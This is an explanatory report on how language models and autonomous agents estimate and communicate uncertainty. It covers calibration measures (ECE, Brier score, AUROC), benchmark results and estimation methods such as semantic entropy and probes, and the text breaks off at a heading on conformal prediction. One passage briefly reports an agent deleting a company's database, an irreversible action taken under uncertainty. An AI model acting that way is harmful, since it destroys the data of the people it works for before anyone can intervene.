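# How AI systems communicate uncertainty, and why it matters for autonomous agents

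## What it means for an AI system to be uncertain

An AI system is uncertain when the information available to it does not settle which answer is right or which action to take. The people who use or supervise the system need to know about that uncertainty so they can decide what to check before they rely on a result. Researchers call measuring it uncertainty quantification, and for years they worked almost entirely on systems that answer one question at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on the subject and found hardly any from before 2024 about systems that also act, by running code or buying things.

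### Text built from probabilities

Most current systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such picks.

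The probabilities carry some information about doubt. For the capital of France, nearly all the probability falls on ways of writing "Paris". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of rare knowledge, the US station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first aired. For that question, the probability may be spread over half a dozen stations. The reader sees only the station the software picks, in a sentence with the same grammar and even tone as the one about Paris.

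Language models seldom use hedges, words such as "probably" that weaken a claim, unless prompted. Yona and colleagues attribute this to the authoritative tone of the internet text that models learn from. Steyvers and Peters (2025) warn in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that people rely heavily on hedges when they judge an answer, so the absence of hedges may by itself raise trust in the output.

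### From answers to actions

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. The model writes a structured line of text, such as a flight search with an airport and a date filled in. The surrounding software then runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input.

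*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of booking a flight, which is also useful here. Suppose a traveller writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon in early June, nothing too expensive." The agent looks up the traveller's account, searches for fares, and at some point has to choose between paying for a seat and asking about dates, budget or layovers. The trajectory is the whole sequence of the agent's actions and their results, from the first message to the final confirmation. The overseer is the person or system responsible for checking, approving or stopping the work, such as the traveller who confirms the payment or a monitoring program at the travel company.

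An agent's trajectory has many more sources of uncertainty than a single answer. Oh and colleagues write its total uncertainty as the sum of the uncertainty about the opening request and, at every turn, the uncertainty about which action the agent will take and about what the tool or the user will send back. Most research on question answering estimates only one of these terms, the uncertainty about the answer given the question.

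### Chance and missing knowledge

Statisticians have long separated two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the task itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips no model could predict with better than 50% accuracy, even with more context or training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model does not know but could in principle learn, such as an airline's current baggage fee.

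The distinction has a mathematical form. Imagine a collection of candidate models, each with its own parameters θ, that all fit the training data. For a question x with possible answers y, Lin and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

$$H\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\right) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H\left(p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)\right] + I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

H is entropy, which for a two-way question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). The left side is the entropy of the candidates' averaged prediction. The right side adds the average of the candidates' individual entropies, which is the aleatoric part, to the amount by which the candidates disagree, which is the epistemic part. If every candidate gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half the candidates are certain of heads and the other half are certain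 of tails, the averaged prediction is still fifty-fifty and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic and more data could remove it.

This is awkward to apply to a real language model, because a company deploys one model, not a collection, and with a single candidate the disagreement term is always zero. Lin and colleagues point out that the model's ignorance is then counted as noise in the task. Researchers also dispute the definitions. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider two candidates that are certain of opposite outcomes. They show that this case counts as maximal epistemic uncertainty for researchers who measure disagreement, and as close to none for those who count how many candidates remain.

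The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear for agents, because they can ask questions. The traveller's message doesn't specify what "early June" means, so the doubt looks irreducible when the message arrives, but one question to the traveller would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that whether such doubt is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's point of view, though they grant that the two words still convey a rough intention if a writer defines them. Lin and colleagues call a request with several valid readings aleatoric, which is sensible because the ambiguity is in the request and no amount of training would remove it. Such ambiguity is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, are ambiguous. Their own example is the release date of the first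 Harry Potter film, which depends on the country.

### Five sources and their remedies

Three more sources of uncertainty arise when a model uses tools and works alongside other agents. The classification below follows Lin and colleagues, and the examples come from the booking.

| Source of uncertainty | In the flight booking | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself (aleatoric) | "Early June" fits several departure dates, and "nothing too expensive" sets no limit | Ask the traveller |
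| Missing knowledge (epistemic) | The airline changed its baggage fees after the model's training ended | Look it up, or hand the question to someone who knows |
| Tools and surroundings | Two fare services return different prices for the same seat | Verify: repeat the query or check another source |
| Errors from earlier steps | The agent took the departure city from an old booking, and every later search starts there | Replan from the point of the error |
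| Claims from other agents | A second agent reports that the fare is refundable but never opened the fare conditions | Weigh the claim by its basis, and keep any dissenting view |

Uncertainty about a tool's output comes from outside the model, so examining the model more closely cannot reveal it. For example, an outdated price looks exactly like a current one. Errors from earlier steps are hard to notice because the agent treats the results of those steps as correct. If it has recorded the wrong departure city, a search from that city can run without problems and still return results for the wrong trip.

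Claims from other agents matter more as agents delegate parts of their work to subagents. An agent that accepts a confident claim also takes on any uncertainty behind it, often without a record of its source. Having several agents vote does not reliably help. Lin and colleagues note that agents may share a training history, in which case they can agree because they all made the same error.

### Why one confidence number is too coarse

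Suppose the booking agent reports 50% confidence in its next step. Nothing in that figure tells the overseer which row of the table applies. Kirchhof and colleagues supply a formula that shows why. If t stands for the tasks the user might have in mind and x for the conversation so far, the probability of an output y is, for a finite list of tasks,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t} P(y\mid t)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Suppose a traveller's message is equally likely to mean that they want the cheapest flight or the fastest, and each reading has one obvious best flight. The output probability then splits equally between two flights, although the model has no doubt about which flight suits which reading. The split would be identical if the traveller had plainly asked for the cheapest flight and the model could not tell which of the two was cheaper. Asking the traveller resolves the first case, while a fare search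 resolves the second. Oh and colleagues observe that probabilities can also spread out because a step has several equally good actions, in which case nothing needs to be resolved.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes the problems that arise when an agent reports only a single confidence score. Told to "find me a shirt", with no colour or size, the agent can report low confidence, which looks the same as low confidence on a hard but clear task. It can also choose an arbitrary interpretation and report high confidence, in which case nothing signals the failure. Matsnev instead prompts the agent at every step to rate both its confidence in the action and how much the request leaves unspecified. When the second rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

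To test this, he removed details from half the tasks in two simulated settings, online shopping and household chores, and ran five models on them. On the household tasks, the score for asking at the right times (F1, which penalises both needless and missed questions) was 73% higher on average with the split than with a single confidence number. But across all his benchmarks, the average task completion rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the agents spent effort debating whether the request was complete. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 also asked in only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping tasks, which suggests that a separate channel for vagueness helps little when the model doesn't detect the vagueness.

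When an AI system writes for a human reader, its wording can give the reason for its doubt. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X", which invites the user to explain, with "I do not recall X", which invites a search. A plain number is still useful when the recipient is another program because, as Kirchhof and colleagues concede, a program can compare a number with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a sentence.

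### Being uncertain, estimating it, communicating it

Much confusion in this field comes from running together a model's uncertainty, an estimate of that uncertainty, and a message about it.

Yona and colleagues call a model uncertain of an answer if it would probably give a conflicting one when run again. If ten runs of the booking agent from the same message end with 2 June four times and 5 June six times, the agent is uncertain about the date, whether or not anyone measures it. An estimate is a usable measure of that uncertainty, obtained by reading the token probabilities, comparing repeated runs or examining the numerical activity inside the network. The system communicates its uncertainty when the estimate reaches a user or overseer as a hedge, a number or a question.

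Any of these can be present without the next. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a model whose internal estimate of its confidence did not reach the reader. The two-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL answered questions about images that the experimenters had degraded in 19 different ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout, even in a low-light condition where only 22% of its answers were right. A confidence measure taken from inside the model on the same predictions separated right answers from wrong ones well, scoring 0.82 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study tested one small model with about 100 images per condition, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems.

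*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports experiments that altered or blocked signals inside three mid-sized models. The results suggest that these models form a confidence signal while producing an answer, store it at the position just after the answer, and use it to state a number only when someone requests one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, with confidence computed from token probabilities, yet each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. Stated confidence therefore contains some information that token probabilities don't, though it predicted accuracy less well.

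Expressing doubt in words or numbers also tends to make it less precise. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, meaning they most closely matched how often the answers were correct. Agreement among repeated answers ranked second, followed by hedging phrases and then stated numbers. In ordinary use, however, people see the model's stated confidence rather than its internal confidence, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

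Better communication of uncertainty cannot reveal every error. A model may give the same wrong answer on every run while every internal signal indicates high confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and only more knowledge or an outside check will catch them.

### When an unsure system acts

A person who reads a doubtful answer can check it before acting, but an agent may act on it before anyone sees it. For example, a traveller can compare prices after receiving a doubtful fare quote, but loses the money if an agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket from the wrong city. Oh and colleagues describe agents that act before resolving an ambiguity, carry errors through long sequences of actions, or commit to outcomes that are difficult or impossible to undo, as when an agent deleted a database at the company PocketOS. The International AI Safety Report 2026,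 as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, also warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

An agent has to act on its uncertainty while it works, including when it decides whether to search and which results to trust, as well as express it clearly in its final message. Yona and colleagues describe uncertainty that guides an agent's actions in this way as a "control layer".

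How often the danger is real depends on what agents do and whether anyone is supervising them. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public programming interface, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 0.8% figure can understate how many tasks carry a risk, because a task such as a booking needs only one irreversible call, the payment. Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

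## Calibration and how it is measured

An overseer can use an agent's confidence to decide what to check only if they know how that confidence relates to results. The basic test is calibration, the agreement between the two. Let c be the confidence a system reports in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

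$$\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$$

A calibrated booking agent that reports 80% confidence in each of 100 fare quotes gets about 80 of them right. An agent that gets only 60 right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident. A single quote can't show whether an agent is calibrated, because even a calibrated agent gets about one in five of its 80% quotes wrong. Because of how models are trained, calibrated models can still fabricate facts.

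### Three ways to score confidence

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort n answers into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and weight each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar{c}_b-\bar{y}_b\right|$$

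Here bin b holds n_b answers, with average confidence c̄_b and a share ȳ_b of right answers.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, 0 is perfect, and a system that reports 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the system reports c, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when c equals q.

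AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would leave AUROC unchanged.

A example with ten answers shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a system gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives five more at 60% and again gets three right. The 90% bin is off by 0.3, the 60% bin is exactly right, and each holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each 90% answer adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each 60% answer adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 2.85, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.285. AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance,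 because the answers at 90% were right no more often than the answers at 60%.

If the system instead reports 60% for all ten answers, the ECE falls to 0, because six of the ten are right, and the Brier score falls to 0.24. Both measures improve, but users still can't tell from the confidence which answers to doubt. The table also shows the opposite case, where the system reports 80% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one.

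| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers (three right), 60% for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the six right answers, 50% for the four wrong ones | 0.32 | 0.124 | 1 |

A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains the pattern. As Lin and colleagues describe it, Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score into a reliability term, which is 0 under perfect calibration, a resolution term, which grows as confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, and a base-rate term that no forecaster can reduce:

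$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{base rate}$$

With six right answers out of ten, the base-rate term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row of the table. Mixing 90% and 60% adds 0.045 for poor calibration and subtracts nothing for resolution. Reporting 60% for every answer removes the 0.045. Reporting 80% and 50% adds 0.124 for poor calibration, the most of the three, but subtracts the full 0.24 for resolution because every right answer got 80% and every wrong one got 50%.

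Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate properties, useful for different tasks. A travel company needs calibration to estimate how many of next month's bookings will go wrong, and discrimination to choose which ones to check if a reviewer has time for only 50. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone who knows the track record of the system in the last row can treat its "50%" answers as wrong, but if a system gives every answer 60%, rescaling that number can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

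### Good ranking with bad percentages

A real model can be poor at one and fairly good at the other, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found with research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. An audit left 87 problems. The model's average stated probability for these was 62%, and it solved nine (10%). Its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, well above the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time.

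AUROC, however, was 0.714. The 17 problems to which the model gave at least 75% included four of the nine it solved, a success rate of 24%, against 7% for the rest. A mathematician who took the percentages literally would have expected about 54 solutions, but using them only to choose which problems to try first would have saved a good deal of computing time. The AUROC figure is rough because the model solved only nine problems, several of them closely linked. The experiment also included no problems to which the model gave less than 50%, and the model might have behaved differently on those.

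### What can distort the figures

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If four of the five 60% answers in the earlier example were right, that bin would be 0.2 underconfident. The 90% bin is 0.3 overconfident, so the ECE would be 0.25. Putting all ten answers in a single bin would reduce the ECE to 0.05, because the errors nearly cancel when average confidence (75%) is compared with overall accuracy (70%). Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins, and whether they have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers, can change which method scores best. The choice made little difference in the mathematics study because the model was overconfident in every bin, so the errors could not cancel.

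Small samples also make ECE unreliable. In the example above, one more right answer raised the two-bin ECE from 0.15 to 0.25. Small bins can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated, because five answers given at 90% confidence can be 80% or 100% correct but not 90%. In the mathematics study, the top bin held a single problem, which the model failed to solve.

Answer length can make a measure of confidence look more informative than it is. One measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006, regardless of their content. If a model also tends to write more when it is wrong, the measure will separate right answers from wrong ones, but a word count would do that too. Adjusting for length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, according to Lin and colleagues.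 Agents are especially prone to this problem because their trajectories vary so much in length.

All these measures also need someone to decide which answers are right. Khaitan and colleagues checked every proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics step by step, but still had to make judgement calls. Two of the model's answers were correct for the problems as written but exploited missing conditions in the wording. The AUROC is 0.660 if those two count as successes and 0.718 if they count as failures.

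In large tests, another AI model usually marks the answers, and the choice of grader can affect the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, upgraded its graders in August and attributed a slight rise in scores to the better marking. Calibration is harder to measure for agents, because whether a step was right may depend on what happens later, and good calibration at every step doesn't guarantee good calibration over the whole task.

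### How well calibrated current models are

The best recent models are reasonably well calibrated on some tests, but overconfidence is still common and varies widely between models of similar ability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a confidence for each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

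A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. But Brier scores also depend on accuracy, through Murphy's base-rate term. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by reporting that figure as its confidence on every question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Varying the confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. One volunteer is thin evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that high accuracy can give a model a good Brier score even when varying its confidence adds relatively little.

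*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit of systems that look up answers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores fell between 90% and 100%, so they gave a reviewer little help in choosing which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported a wider range of confidence scores, and was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

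On mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reported average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that no other model's error was respectably low. At the highest confidence level, where a user is most likely to accept an answer unchecked, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

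Calibration errors are larger on harder questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists each model's root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The first system in the worked example would score 0.21 on this measure, against an ECE of 0.15. When the exam first appeared in early 2025, models had errors above 80 percentage points and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) soon reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

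The ten highest-ranked entries today have listed calibration errors of 20 to 57 points. Accuracy is a weak predictor of this error. Two entries that answer 46.5% and 46.4% of the questions correctly have errors of 20 and 51 points. These numbers probably overstate models' overconfidence in ordinary use, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. That rule favours questions that tend to produce plausible wrong answers.

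### Tests that let a model decline

Some tests measure whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, without using a confidence figure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a declined question scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

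Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It gets 79% of the questions right for a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers divided by all the questions that a model did not get right. Although Fable 5.2 has the best net score, its hallucination rate works out at about 57% (12 out of 21).

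On the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate alone is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless. On the earlier version, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43, with 67% of its answers right and about 24% wrong. In October 2026, version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from Fable 5.1's 43 to Fable 5.2's 67 therefore probably understates the improvement.

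Models with similar net scores can also behave differently. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and that its net score was slightly lower. For a user who can't check the answers, the extra wrong ones may matter more than the small difference in score.

Developers' reports don't always include figures that outsiders can compare. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card's section on hallucinations has no measure of calibration. OpenAI cautions that it chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, so the error rates don't show how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

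## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty need different levels of access to the model. A researcher who has downloaded an open model such as Qwen3 can inspect its token probabilities and internal activity, while a customer of a commercial service may see only the text it produces.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. Because multiplying the token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful, researchers usually average their logarithms over the N tokens of the answer instead:

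$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here x is the question, s_i is the i-th token of the answer, and s_{<i} is everything before it. Perplexity, a common version, is the exponential of the negative of this average. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options at each token.

One can also estimate the entropy over all the answers the model might give, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital is Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The entropy over wordings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms; a bit is 0.69 nats), even though the model has no doubt about the answer.

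Many users can't calculate any of this because, as Oh and colleagues point out, most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities. Companies may withhold them because detailed probabilities would help a rival train a copy of the model.

Where a model's token probabilities are available, they rank answers better than they predict accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested perplexity on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 0.81 on PopQA, which asks about named people and things. The calibration errors (ECE) were 0.69 and 0.32, so a user could sort answers by this score but couldn't read it as the chance that an answer is correct.

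### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Semantic entropy solves the problem of wording by measuring entropy over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times and had a second model group the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If group c has probability P(c | x), the semantic entropy is

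$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Suppose someone asks ten times what an airline charges for a checked bag, and gets ten differently worded answers. Six mean €30, three mean €45 and one means that the bag is free. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$\text{SE}=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}$$

Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers meant €30, the semantic entropy would be 0.

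This calculation uses the "discrete" version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two versions performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

The grouping can separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups, so it reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

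A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the bag really costs €45 and all ten answers say €30, the score is 0, the same as for a model that knows the fee. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measured this effect on four open models. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's top answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy and no right answer can score lower.

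Self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, may make up a growing share of all errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A model can also become consistent in its errors partway through a long answer. Once it has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of the text it reads next, and more false claims can follow with little sign of uncertainty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, using four Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them.

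Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the compute needed. Sampling an agent's actions also requires deciding which actions count as the same. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, and that two identical calls can return different results if something has changed in between.

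### Asking the model for a number

The history of this approach usually starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath's team found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, although later training on human feedback could make them overconfident. The team also introduced a self-check called P(True), in which the model sees a question with its own proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the token "True". The check worked better in larger models, and when the prompt also listed other answers the model had produced.

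P(True) still needs token probabilities. In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to write its confidence as part of the answer, so that it can be read from the text alone. By 2023, researchers were getting confidence numbers from ordinary chat models through prompts alone, and found that the results depended on the prompt's wording and the reply's format.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to get a better confidence estimate. A prompt can ask the model to reason before it gives a confidence, or to list several candidate answers with a confidence for each. DiNCo checks whether the model also gives high confidence to incompatible answers. Suppose a model gives 90% to a bag fee of €30 but, when asked about the alternatives separately, gives 60% to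 €45 and 30% to the bag being free. These add up to 180%, so DiNCo in its simplest form divides the 90% by 1.8 to get 50%. It then averages the result with a measure of agreement among repeated answers.

The main objection to stated confidence is that the number is just more generated text. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication instead of what the model knows. Stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones much better in some models than in others. On SimpleQA, Tao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for the small GPT-5-nano, 0.72 for GPT-5, and 0.49, no better than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

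Newer models do better in some respects. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts that matched their stated confidence more closely than their predecessors did, though a verdict and the stated confidence can agree and both be wrong. More reasoning can also help. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort.

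A model may use too little of the confidence scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, when the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave less than 90% confidence to only five answers. Four of those were wrong, so its lower confidence was informative, but it gave 90% or more to another 22 wrong answers.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, record the activations at the last token of each reply, and label each reply right or wrong. They then fit the classifier to these examples. In the simplest kind, logistic regression, the estimated probability that an answer is right is

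$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights learned from the examples. After training, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

Probes detect some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for probes trained and tested on the same set of questions. The range fell to 0.69 to 0.79 when the training questions came from a different set. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their logistic-regression probe did worse on unfamiliar data, which matters in practice because users' questions rarely match a training set.

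Adding a second model improves the results. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 with matching training questions. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

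In one test, the larger model's probe, used alone, scored higher (0.87) than the answering model's probe (0.83). A customer who can't see a closed model's activations might therefore check its answers by probing an open model that reads them.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy itself. This estimates uncertainty without repeated sampling, but a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly would also miss self-consistent errors.

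### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

In the baggage example, the entropy of 0.90 nats could arise because the model doesn't know the fee, or because the fee depends on the route and the question didn't mention one. The entropy decomposition introduced earlier would distinguish these cases, but it requires several models because its epistemic term measures disagreement among them. Ten answers from one deployed model are enough to estimate the total entropy but not to separate its two parts, because they are all drawn from the same set of probabilities.

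Lin and colleagues describe several substitutes. One is to train small add-ons, called adapters, for the same model and treat the model with each adapter as a separate candidate. Another is to write out the possible readings of a question and have the model answer each one. If the answers differ between readings but are stable within each, the ambiguity is in the question.

A third method is to put one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and ask the question again. If the model has learned that a coin is fair, seeing "heads" shouldn't change its prediction. But seeing "€45" may well make it repeat "€45" if it hasn't learned the baggage fee. The strength of the earlier answer's influence on the new one gives a lower bound on the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

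### Conformal prediction

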